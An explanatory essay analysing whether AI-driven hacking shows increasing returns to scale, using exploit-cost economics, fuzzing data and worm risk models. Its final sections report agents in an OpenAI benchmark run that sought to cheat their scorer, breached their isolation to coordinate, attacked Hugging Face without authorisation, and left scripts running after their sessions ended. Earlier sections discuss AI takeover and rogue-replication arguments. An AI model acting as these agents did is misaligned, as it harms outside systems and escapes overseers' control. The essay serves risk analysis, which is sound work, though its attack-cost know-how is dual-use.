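# Increasing returns to scale in hacking by AI systems

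## What would increasing returns to scale in hacking mean?

Hacking means making computers do things their owners have not allowed. For most of hacking's history, people did the skilled work, so a group that wanted to attack more targets had to find more people. AI systems can now do much of that work. Several writers on AI risk argue that this changes how hacking grows, because whoever holds a capable model can copy it, the copies can attack at the same time, and the computers they capture can run still more copies. Economists say an activity has "increasing returns to scale" when its output grows by a larger proportion than its inputs. The term accurately describes only one part of this argument.

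### A break-in and its vocabulary

Suppose 10,000 offices run the same file-sharing program, and a programming mistake lets strangers in without a password. A flaw like this, in software or in how it is configured, is called a vulnerability. An intruder finds it and writes an exploit, a small program that uses the flaw to take control of an office's server. The vulnerability is called a zero-day because the software's maker does not yet know about it and so has no fix to offer.

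Some weeks later, an employee notices odd traffic on the server. The time between the break-in and its discovery is called the dwell time. The office tells the program's maker, who publishes a patch, which is a change to the program that removes the flaw. The patch protects a server only once somebody installs it, so if 3,000 offices wait until spring to do that, the old exploit keeps working on their servers until then.

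The intruder may want more than one server's files. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person directing each step. A botnet is a group of compromised machines under common control. DARPA's *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems*, a US military research programme, aimed to neutralise botnets even where the owners of the captured networks were unaware of the infection.

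The intruder could also be an AI model. Each running copy of the model is called an instance, and a thousand instances amount to a thousand intruders with the same training. Large models usually run on GPUs, specialised processors that many ordinary office machines lack. A company that runs its model on its own hardware can watch what customers do and cut them off. It has no such control over an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that training produced) anyone can download and run on their own hardware or somebody else's. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier expects people to pass around such models without guardrails, as amateurs once passed around ready-made attack tools.

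### The argument and its authors

The strongest form of the argument requires only a model about as good at hacking as a competent professional. Its operator pays once to find a vulnerability and build an exploit, then uses the exploit on every machine that has the flaw. Thousands of instances attack thousands of targets at once and share what they find. Some of the captured machines have enough computing power to run more instances, and others hold passwords or connections that lead to new targets. Because defenders have to recruit and train people and the attacker does not, an attack that starts small can outgrow the defenders' capacity to stop it.

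Parts of this idea appear in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which counts hacking among six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists uses for hacking that include stealing hardware, money and infrastructure and escaping human control. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. In his takeover scenario, the AI becomes powerful mainly by improving itself, and hacking is one of the things it then does well.

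In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumes AI systems of only roughly human ability and argues that the danger comes from their numbers. On his assumptions, the computing power that trained the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. He then considers a world where people have deliberately kept the number of copies small. There, he writes, "a single AI could hack into enough servers" to make a few copies of itself, recruit human allies, earn money and acquire more server space. Hacking starts this process, but most of the later growth comes from money and rented machines, so Karnofsky can be right about numbers even if hacking itself scales poorly.

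Security writers have approached the question in terms of cost and speed. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), Schneier predicted that AI systems would find and exploit vulnerabilities in social and political systems, as well as in computers, "at an unprecedented speed, scale, and scope". In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Schneier wrote that AI can "turn rare expertise into commodity capabilities", and described a possible "singularity event for cyber attackers". They also sketched how defenders might use AI to find and repair flaws before software ships, and called their forecasts speculations. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* is more cautious, concluding that less sophisticated criminal groups, as well as states, could potentially mount large-scale attacks.

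Statements from 2026 are bolder. In January Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compared powerful AI to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. He suggested that such a country, if hostile, could take over connected infrastructure and devices (Fortune, 2026). By September he could point to a real incident in which OpenAI's agents had used a message board to share vulnerabilities and coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) cites his warning that such a swarm could take over internet infrastructure through persistent botnets, and adds a mathematical theory of how a population of agents might grow by compromising computers and deploying more agents on them.

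*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment with a worm, a self-spreading program, built on open-weight models. Because the worm runs on stolen computing power, "the attacker's marginal cost per new infection is zero", according to the paper. Marginal cost is the added cost of attacking one more target, so it excludes whatever the attacker spent on building the worm.

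The attacker may be a person or an AI system acting on its own. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats these as separate threats, and notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has analysed the second threat, which it calls "rogue replication". The attacker's motive affects how likely an attack is much more than it affects how the attack grows once begun.

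### Three claims in one

The argument joins three claims, and each could be true while the other two are false.

The copying claim is that the average cost per target falls as the number of targets rises, because finding a flaw and building an exploit is expensive but reusing the exploit is cheap. A single AI instance attacking one machine at a time could show this effect.

The parallel claim is that many instances achieve more than one does. On the weak reading, a thousand instances do a thousand times as much work as one. On the strong reading, the instances help each other enough that each accomplishes more than it would have alone.

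The feedback claim is that captured machines supply computing power, money or access, which the attacker uses to capture more machines. This could happen even if exploits are expensive and the AI instances don't communicate with each other.

### Returns to scale, economies of scale and compounding

Returns to scale describe how output changes when every input grows in the same proportion. Let x stand for all the inputs (instances, processors, exploits, human attention) and f(x) for the number of machines captured in a month. Returns are constant if f(2x) = 2f(x), increasing if f(2x) is greater than 2f(x), and decreasing if it is smaller. Returns to scale differ from economies of scale, in which average spending per captured machine falls as the number of captures rises, and from compounding, in which the attacker uses what it has captured to capture more over time.

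Returns to scale and economies of scale are closely related. If input prices stay fixed, increasing returns lower the average cost. A one-off expense such as an exploit produces both for a while, because an attacker who doubles the budget doesn't have to buy the exploit again. Once the exploit is a trivial share of the budget, doubling the spending captures only about twice as many machines. But neither increasing returns nor economies of scale guarantees the other. An attacker whose growing operation bids up the price of zero-days can have increasing returns and a rising average cost. A bulk discount on rented processors can lower an attacker's average cost even when returns are constant.

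Compounding is different from increasing returns to scale. Suppose an attacker controls 100 machines and the total grows by 10% a day. After 30 days the attacker controls 100 × 1.1³⁰, or about 1,745 machines. Returns to scale are constant during this growth, because each machine brings in a tenth of a machine per day on day 30, just as it did on day 1. An attacker who starts with 200 machines ends with about 3,490, twice as many.

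The table varies the example. The figures are invented, and every row starts with 100 machines and 10 captures on the first day.

| Captures per day | Machines after 30 days |
|---|---|
| Always 10, because captured machines take no part in the attack | 400 |
| In proportion to the square root of the machines held (compounding, decreasing returns) | about 614 |
| A tenth of the machines held (compounding, constant returns) | about 1,745 |
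| A tenth at first, with the yield per machine rising about 7% at each doubling (compounding, increasing returns) | about 2,750 |

Cheap attacks alone leave the attacker in the first row. A lower cost per target lets a given budget capture more machines each day, so the total grows faster, but still linearly. Growth compounds only when the attacker puts the captured machines, or the proceeds from them, back into the attack. This can happen even when the cost per target is high. A ransom gang that spends its takings on further break-ins can grow this way even if the hundredth break-in costs as much as the first.

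Crawley and Tanaka use two equations to distinguish compounding from increasing returns. Let N be the number of active agents, μ the fraction of them lost in one round of attempts, and κ the average number of new agents per existing agent after a success. If every agent works alone and succeeds with probability q, the expected change in one round is N(κq − μ). The population grows if κq is greater than μ and shrinks if it is smaller, whatever the population's size. If the agents instead work together on a single attempt, their chance of success p(N) rises with N. The expected change is then N(κp(N) − μ), and doubling the number of agents more than doubles the expected number of new ones.

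Even so, the population may be dying out. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's illustrations, 16 agents succeed with probability 0.10, but the population needs a probability of 0.20 to hold steady. If κ is 1, a fifth of the agents disappear each round, so 16 agents add 1.6 on average and lose 3.2. Their formula gives 32 agents a success probability of about 0.12, so the larger group adds 3.9 and loses 6.4. Doubling the population multiplies the additions by 2.4, but the population still shrinks. Crawley and Tanaka's main result is that a large enough population would grow.

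The increasing returns in this model depend largely on the assumption that after a joint success, each of the collaborating agents can add new agents. The chance of success rises slowly with the number of agents, N, roughly as log N near the tested size. If a success yielded one machine instead of a number proportional to N, doubling N would only slightly raise the chance of gaining that machine, and returns would be decreasing. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and state the assumption openly. Whether real break-ins let every participating agent add new agents is an empirical question.

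### What could hold it back, and what would count as evidence

Three limits recur in the literature. First, a larger campaign gives defenders more to detect, and an attacker who is detected may lose machines, accounts and the secrecy of its exploits. Second, patching leaves fewer machines on which an exploit works, though it does so unevenly. Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in an article that the Berkman Klein Center (2026) summarises, expect perhaps "a few years of constant hacks" while software companies catch up. Third, targets vary, so an exploit that works on one machine may be useless on the next, although *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that AI agents will make it cheaper to tailor an attack to each victim.

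Counting arguments cannot settle whether growth outweighs these limits, so measuring the separate claims would be more useful. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, examines how AI would alter each, and finds no single answer for hacking as a whole.

If total spending per captured machine, including failures and upkeep, falls as campaigns get larger, that supports the copying claim. A flat figure counts against it and would suggest that each target needs fresh work or that exploits stop working before the attacker has spread their cost over enough machines.

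A test of the parallel claim would give each instance the same budget and vary only the number of instances. If captures rise in proportion to the number of instances, the weak reading holds. The strong reading requires captures per instance to rise. A fall would suggest that instances repeat each other's work or wait for each other's messages. A higher chance of breaking into one fixed target is not enough to show increasing returns, because a thousand instances can raise that chance even if each one adds less than the one before.

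Testing the feedback claim requires a stricter count than the number of machines an attacker has accessed. Crawley and Tanaka count a new member of the population only when an additional active system can help to add others; copied model weights or stolen computing power do not qualify by themselves. Evidence for the claim would be several generations of such systems, each capturing the next faster than defenders remove them. There is no feedback, however many machines the attacker has compromised, if the model still runs entirely on hardware the attacker rents, or if the captured machines are too weak to run the model and bring in nothing that can pay for more computing power. Researchers would also need to measure the fraction of systems lost per round at several population sizes, because a loss rate that rises with population could cancel any advantage of having more systems.

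## What does it cost to attack one more target?

The copying claim is about average cost, which has a simple formula:

average cost per target = F/N + c

An attacker spends F once, to find a flaw and build the exploit, and then c on each of N targets, so the average cost per target is F/N + c. If F is $100,000 and c is $10, the average is $110 at 1,000 targets, $11 at 100,000 and $10.10 at a million. It stays above $10 however many targets there are.

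An AI system could lower F, c or both. The table shows how much each saving matters at different sizes.

| Targets | F = $100,000, c = $10 | F = $1,000, c = $10 | F = $100,000, c = $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,010 | $20 | $1,001 |
| 1,000 | $110 | $11 | $101 |
| 100,000 | $11 | $10.01 | $2 |

A cheaper exploit greatly reduces the cost per target of attacking 100 targets, but it saves less than a dollar per target in an attack on 100,000. Reducing the cost of the work on each target makes little difference to the total cost of the smaller attack but greatly lowers that of the larger one.

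### What the attacker pays for each target

Sending an existing exploit to another machine costs almost nothing. Most of c comes from finding the target, adapting the attack to its setup, keeping access long enough to use it, and turning that access into money or something else useful. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research writes that attackers must average their gains over all their attacks, including the failures. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, an attacker who spends $10 per attempt spends $200 per success.

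Good targets are hard to find. Herley (2012) shows in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that as potential victims become rarer, the fraction of them worth attacking drops sharply. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. Herley calculates that the attacker must then find a visible feature that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everybody else. For comparison, even after decades of improvements to the test, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

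Turning access into money can cost more than gaining access. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen bank password usually needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the transfer and sends the money on in a way the bank cannot reverse. A mule is good for one or two transfers before the transfers start to bounce. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits this business, and stealing passwords faster does not produce more mules. Even very large operations may earn little. A botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently made its owners $2.7 million.

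### Scalable and targeted attacks

Attacking one more target was cheap long before AI systems could hack. Once an attacker has the infrastructure in place, sending ten million phishing emails costs negligibly more than sending five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a Threatpost report on a 2010 talk by Herley. Criminals could also buy access to other people's computers in bulk. Herley cites a market price of $100 to $180 per thousand machines in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. AI can hardly make basic access to an ordinary home computer much cheaper.

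The talk presented *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, in which Herley distinguishes two kinds of attack by how their costs grow. In a scalable attack, such as spam or a worm, the total cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked. A targeted attack requires effort for every victim. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. This may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

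Because targeted attackers reach so few people, they need victims worth much more than average. Such people are rare. According to Herley, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, because a small number of very rich people pull the average up. He uses this to argue that most internet users come to no harm, even when they neglect basic precautions, because the attacks that would work on them are not worth the effort.

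The distinction depends partly on the size of the campaign. In the example above, going from 1,000 targets to 2,000 raises the total cost from $110,000 to $120,000, which looks scalable. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 almost doubles it, from $1.1 million to $2.1 million.

### Cheaper tailoring

If a language model can do the work that each victim requires, an attacker may no longer have to choose between reaching many people and treating each one individually. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, make this argument with a small economic model:

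value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

Profit per victim is what the attacker takes from each victim minus c. The attack is profitable only if the number of victims exceeds F divided by that profit. If that profit is $20, a $100,000 exploit requires more than 5,000 victims, while a $1,000 exploit requires more than 50.

An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, not a thousand times cheaper. Criminals have therefore ignored software with few users. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* makes the same point about infrastructure, some of which depends on barely maintained components that few attackers have had reason to study.

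Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for flaws in the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The run cost $270, or $1.35 per extension. The model flagged 54 possible flaws. The researchers checked each by hand and confirmed 19, including three of high severity. Model use therefore cost $90 per high-severity flaw, excluding the cost of checking. The model could not yet build working demonstrations of the attacks. Companies with millions of users pay an average of $501 for a report of this type of flaw. A flaw in an extension with a few hundred users would be worth much less to a criminal, and the researchers thought it highly unlikely that the attack would be profitable at 2025 prices.

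Their other experiments tried to get more out of each victim. They used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, as a stand-in for stolen mail. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 to run and found slightly more than 300 passwords, though about 30% of its hits were wrong. A language model found more than 600, with under 5% wrong, but cost $60 to $100. The extra expense is worthwhile if a password is worth more than 40 cents. Finding material for blackmail took a stronger model, which correctly identified an employee who was having an affair with a colleague. Running that model on the whole collection would cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee.

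In another test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a bank's website to send $500 to an address the researchers had chosen. This took 11 clicks and 7 text entries and cost $3. The real bank asks for a second confirmation, which would have stopped the theft. A person paid $60 an hour could do the same in three minutes, also for $3, so the model was no cheaper. But an attacker could use it to run a thousand such sessions at once without hiring anybody.

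Carlini and colleagues accept that several of their attacks were too expensive to use widely, but they argue from falling model prices. GPT-4o mini cost less than a hundredth of what the original GPT-4 did at launch, and was better at finding the passwords. Another fall of that size would bring the bank session down to 3 cents. Attackers would still face the second confirmation and the shortage of mules, so the total cost per victim would fall by a much smaller proportion than the price of the model.

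Small organisations have the most to lose if tailoring attacks becomes cheap. *Offense at Scale* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, describes a software business with 50 employees. Expert intruders leave the business alone because they have more valuable targets, and its defences may contribute little to its safety. Irregular calls this protection "attacker scarcity" and expects AI to erode it. The argument fits Herley's economics, but Irregular gives no figures for the cost per target, so it cannot show how much AI has eroded this protection.

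### Prices of AI-built exploits

By 2026 AI systems were building exploits as well as finding flaws, and several research groups had published what this cost them. The lowest costs are for small pieces of software. The system in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) attacks packages that programmers use as building blocks for JavaScript programs. It cost about 9 cents per package to run, or 5 cents per valid exploit, because some packages yielded several exploits. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) reports 97 cents and about eight minutes per suspected vulnerability. The most expensive case cost $3.49 and was a false alarm.

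Harder tasks cost more, especially when failed attempts are counted. In *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026), a system built on the open-weight model GLM-5.3 attempted the 869 cases in the ExploitGym benchmark at an average cost of $20.91 per case. It succeeded in 157, so each working exploit cost about $116. GPT-5.5 cost $35.43 per case and succeeded in 129, or about $239 per exploit. With the older GLM-5.2, each exploit cost about $53.

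All these prices cover only the use of the models on test collections, not the wages of the people who built the systems, and nobody was defending the targets. Still, they are far below the $1,000 that Carlini and colleagues treated as a modest up-front cost for a human attacker.

Such an expense belongs in F if the targets share a flaw, because the attacker pays it only once, and in c if each target has a different flaw. *Mako* (2026) describes an AI system that broke into 104 practice websites for $478.99, or about $4.61 each, and calls the marginal cost of turning a web address into a verified exploit "negligible". That is fair for one website, but if 100,000 websites each needed their own run, the bill would be about $461,000, more than four times the price of the single exploit in the first example. The average cost per website would not fall as the attacker added more.

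### The most expensive exploits

A 5-cent exploit for an obscure package is very different from one that can take over millions of computers. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), focuses on what it calls "elite exploits", which work on more than 10 million systems without the victim clicking on anything and give the attacker at least administrator-level control.

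Halstead and Righetti put the cost of developing a worm at roughly $100,000 to $1 million. They base this on EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that took analysts at the US National Security Agency nearly a year to develop. Salaries and overheads for that work would come to $182,000 if one person did it, or $910,000 if five did. The part of a worm that encrypts or wipes the victim's files sells for about $1,000.

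About 400 million systems were vulnerable to EternalBlue before Microsoft issued a patch. Spread across those systems, even the highest estimate of the exploit's cost is less than a quarter of a cent each. The price of an elite exploit hardly affects the cost of attacking one more target, but most people can't afford one. In the classification that Halstead and Righetti use, an individual professional hacker has at most $10,000 to spend on an operation.

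They call elite exploits the bottleneck for destructive worms partly because of what happened after the EternalBlue exploit leaked in April 2017. By the end of June, WannaCry had used it to cause about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. No other worm since 2009 was comparable in the data they examined. Market prices also support this view, since brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, and that price would collapse if tens of thousands of individual hackers could make one.

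Some evidence also suggests that elite exploits are not the bottleneck. Anybody could download the leaked exploits, but state hackers were behind both worms, so the remaining work must have been difficult for amateurs. Halstead and Righetti also accept that a worm might combine several weaker exploits, and they leave out worms that change their own code as they spread. An attacker who took either route might not need an elite exploit.

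Their risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class i, they multiply the probability that its members could launch a destructive worm within a year by the probability that at least one would want to. Call the result pᵢ. The chance of at least one attack is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)

and multiplying this by the damage from one attack gives the expected loss. If only two classes posed a threat, with probabilities of 10% and 20%, the chance of an attack would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. At $10 billion per attack, the expected loss would be $2.8 billion a year.

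Halstead and Righetti then imagine an open-weight model without safeguards that lets a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. They estimate that this would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. They assume that AI raises only the attackers' capability and that the damage from each worm stays the same. The risk rises because more people can launch a worm, so the estimate is not evidence of increasing returns for any one attacker.

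They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered the first round in July and August 2025, and four experts and 13 superforecasters answered a second, which ended in January 2026. In the first round, the median expert gave a 41% chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 if such a model existed, about 3.5 times the chance without one. The median superforecaster gave a 15% chance, three times the chance without one.

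The agreement on a roughly threefold rise is more informative than either percentage. Halstead and Righetti recruited whoever was available, and gave respondents a 16-page version of their own analysis (without its probability estimates) before asking the questions. The median expert expected AI to reach the imagined capability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but both groups answered before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model much better than earlier ones at developing exploits. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative.

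### Can the marginal cost be zero?

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* claims that the marginal cost is zero, which is reasonable if cost means money. The attacker pays nothing for the next infection because the worm runs on other people's computers, so spending per target is the fixed cost F divided by the number of targets N, which keeps falling as the worm spreads.

Herley argued against the idea that attacks are free well before such worms existed. If attacking cost nothing, he said, criminals would attack every target continuously, and people would ask why there was so little spam instead of why there was so much. Something other than the price of sending a message must hold attackers back.

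A worm running on stolen hardware needs time to attack each additional target. If adapting to a target took eight minutes, the time it took to build an exploit in *A Multi-Agent Framework*, one instance of the worm would need about a year and a half to get through 100,000 targets. A thousand instances would need about 13 hours, but the attacker would first have to capture the machines to run them on.

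Model calls are limited too, even when somebody else pays for the electricity. Mako processed about a billion tokens (fragments of words) for its 104 websites, or about 10 million per site. A captured processor can handle only so many tokens a day, so attacking a hopeless target leaves fewer for a promising one. The attacker also gives up any money they could have made by selling the machine or using it for something else.

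Each attempt also risks exposing the operation. If every attack had a 1-in-10,000 chance of revealing an exploit that costs $100,000 to replace, that risk would add an average of $10 to the cost of each target.

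## What is gained by running many AI attackers at once?

Somebody who controls a thousand instances of a model can send them all at one target, give each its own target, or have them look together for a vulnerability nobody knows about. The weak reading of the parallel claim is that output grows in proportion to the number of instances, and the strong reading is that it grows faster than that, but neither reading holds for all three jobs.

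### Many tries at one target

Suppose one instance has a chance p of breaking into a particular network in a single try, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If N instances try independently, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 tries and 99% after 500. The first try adds 1 percentage point to that chance, the hundredth adds about 0.37 points, and the five-hundredth adds less than 0.01.

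Returns diminish very little while N is much smaller than 1/p. If one try has a 1% chance of success, ten tries have a 9.6% chance, almost ten times as high. Extra instances therefore keep their value longest against the hardest targets. If an attacker must get past several layers of defence, p is the chance of passing all of them and may be one in a million. A thousand instances then raise the chance almost exactly a thousandfold, but only to one in a thousand.

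Running tries in parallel also wastes some of them. If each try takes an hour and has a 1% chance of success, a single instance needs 100 hours on average. A hundred instances that start together need about 1.6 hours, but they use about 158 tries, because they all finish the hour even if the first try would have been enough. The attacker uses 58% more tries to succeed about 63 times sooner. That may be worthwhile if the network's owner could install a patch next week.

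### Copies that fail together

The formula assumes that instances succeed or fail independently. Copies of the same model don't, because they have the same training and usually the same tools and instructions, and so tend to have the same gaps. Randomness in the model's output leads the copies to try somewhat different things, but it rarely supplies knowledge that they all lack.

A model might have a 10% chance per try against one network in ten and no chance against the other nine. Its average success rate would be 1%, the same as before. The attacker doesn't know which kind of network it is facing.

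| Tries at one network | Chance of success if tries are independent | Chance if the model can only ever break into one network in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 10% |

If the copies are ever going to succeed, they have almost certainly done so by the hundredth try. A different model or new information about the network would help the attacker more than another 400 copies. This case is extreme, but whenever p varies from target to target, repeated tries succeed less often than the formula predicts from the average p.

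Running more copies of a model does not help with tasks that are impossible. Each of the 869 cases in the ExploitGym benchmark asks a model to attack a program through one particular vulnerability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the benchmark's makers estimate this is impossible in about 30% to 40% of cases. If so, no number of copies could solve more than about 520 to 610 cases without cheating.

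### One try at each of many targets

If each of N instances attacks a different target and has probability p of succeeding, the attacker can expect Np captures. Doubling both the instances and the targets doubles the expected captures, so returns are constant and the weak reading holds. Gaps in ability that the instances share don't change this average, but they make the outcome vary more. For example, if all the targets use a defence that the model can't handle, all the instances fail.

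An attacker with a fixed number of instances usually does better by spreading them over many targets. If each of 100 instances has an independent 1% chance of capturing its target, concentrating them on one target yields 0.63 captures on average, while spreading them over 100 equally good targets yields one. Concentrating them is better only if one target is worth considerably more than the others. Human teams also seem to do better when they spread out. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, a study of teams hunting for software flaws, gives evidence in favor of a "breadth-first" search, which covers many targets before going deep into any of them.

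The instances need to coordinate so that they attack different targets. If 1,000 instances each pick one of 1,000 targets at random, about 368 targets will have no attacker and many others will have several. A shared list of claimed targets prevents this with little overhead.

A shortage of good targets is harder to solve. Suppose 1,000 targets each have a 5% chance of being breached and another 9,000 each have a 0.5% chance. If each instance attacks one target, starting with the weakest, the first 1,000 instances breach 50 targets on average, and the next 9,000 breach only 45 more. Herley's argument that profitable victims are rare applies here too, since running more instances doesn't create more of them.

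### Searching together for new vulnerabilities

Running many AI attackers might seem to help most when they search for vulnerabilities together, because every instance can use what one discovers. The best measurements of how a joint search scales come from fuzzing, a conventional form of automated testing. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes, some of which reveal vulnerabilities.

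Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, collected data from more than four years of processor time, running two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. They simulated larger numbers of machines by treating a long run on one machine as a shorter run on many, so that eight hours on one machine stood for one hour on eight. This assumes that machines share every useful input instantly and without any overhead, so the results overstate how well large searches would do in practice.

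Adding machines sped up the rediscovery of known flaws almost in proportion to the number of machines. In a set of 25 programs, each with one known vulnerability, 512 machines would need less than a minute to match what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But finding additional flaws in a fixed time required exponentially more machines, because each new flaw multiplied the number needed.

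Böhme and Falk illustrate this with Google, which was fuzzing its own and other software on more than 25,000 machines. Suppose those machines stop finding anything, and Google runs 2.5 million for a month and finds five critical bugs. After Google fixes them, an attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would find at most five more.

The repeated-attempts formula explains why. Give each flaw i its own chance pᵢ of turning up in one input. The expected number of flaws found after n inputs is the sum, over all the flaws, of

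1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n

Suppose the most common flaw turns up in half of all inputs, the next in a quarter, the next in an eighth, and so on. Finding ten flaws then takes about a thousand inputs, and finding twenty takes about a million. The later flaws are so rare that the extra machines spend nearly all their time finding the first ten again.

This pattern depends on how common the flaws are. It doesn't hold if only one flaw is left, or if all the flaws are equally easy to find. But it seems to be common in fuzzing. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) describes a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code a fuzzer reached also grew roughly with the logarithm of time.

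Böhme and Falk's curve does not apply directly to AI systems, because a fuzzer draws inputs more or less at random, while a language model can read the code, guess where the programmers went wrong and look there first. It can also read a record of what other instances have ruled out. But a thousand copies of one model are likely to suspect the same places, and they still find the easy flaws first.

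Several practitioners who commented on Böhme and Falk's results pointed out that how hard a flaw is to find isn't fixed, because a better tool can find it with a small fraction of the computing power. A more capable model may therefore find many flaws that its predecessor would have missed at any affordable scale, even if returns to running more copies of either model fall steeply. So an attacker's success after upgrading to a new model isn't evidence for the parallel claim, which concerns only the number of copies.

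Adding computing power can be profitable even when it finds few additional vulnerabilities. If a hundred times the computing power finds only one more vulnerability, but that vulnerability gives access to 10 million computers, the attacker may earn much more than the extra computing cost. However, attackers are competing with defenders, who look for the same vulnerabilities and can fix the ones they find.

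### What sharing adds

Modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and build further inputs from it. Böhme and Falk also found that 32 machines running such fuzzers covered far more code when they pooled these inputs than when each kept its own. Without pooling, adding machines helped little more than it did with fuzzers that don't build on earlier inputs.

Sharing matters even more when an attack has several steps. Suppose a break-in has three steps that must happen in order, and each hourly try at a step has a 1% chance of success. One instance needs 300 hours on average. A hundred instances working separately need about 40 hours before the first gets through all three steps. If they share every success, they can all move to the next step together and need less than five hours.

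Even so, a hundred instances with perfect sharing are only about 63 times as fast as one. Each added instance helps less than the last, since even 10,000 instances would need three hours to take three steps. In this example, sharing turns sharply diminishing returns into nearly constant ones. Returns would increase only if the instances did something together that they couldn't do separately, such as running an experiment that needs several of them.

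### Seven hundred agents against Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large number of AI agents attacked a real company together, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, each working on its own task and supposedly isolated from the others. Some of them had impossible tasks and looked for a way to cheat. On 8 July they found they could leave messages for each other in a shared system for downloading software packages.

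Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were looking for clues about how ExploitGym scored its answers.

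The attack shows how quickly parallel instances can turn to a promising lead. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. Early the next morning it found a way to read files on one of the company's servers, and another agent confirmed the method and posted it. Until then about 20% of the agents on the board had been taking part, but the share soon passed 90%. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a server. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from controlling one server process to having administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

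Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on the 16th. OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible. It found out on 20 July, while investigating an alert from the day before about activity on its internal systems. It had an earlier warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents probing its research network. Staff traced the probing to an earlier ExploitGym run but let the run continue.

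### Division of labour and duplicated work

Several of the breakthroughs came from one or two agents. One agent found both the credentials and the way to read files, and another was the first to run commands. This looks much like repeated attempts at a single target, where many agents try and a few succeed. The board made each success available to hundreds of other agents, which is why the three-step example moves so quickly.

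The agents also ran experiments that a lone agent could not have run, because an attacker with many copies can lose one to learn something useful to the rest. Some tried to find out what the scoring program did after an agent submitted its answer, but by then that agent had stopped running. So agents near the end of their budgets set up scripts that would report to the board after they were gone. One of these scripts revealed the beginning of the command that started the scoring program. In another experiment, an agent tried an action that might permanently crash its own system. It never came back, and the others warned each other not to repeat the test.

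Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, even if it ran for a very long time. This is the best evidence in the incident that running agents in parallel can achieve things that running one agent for longer can't. But Wijk and colleagues find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction, and the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period investigated.

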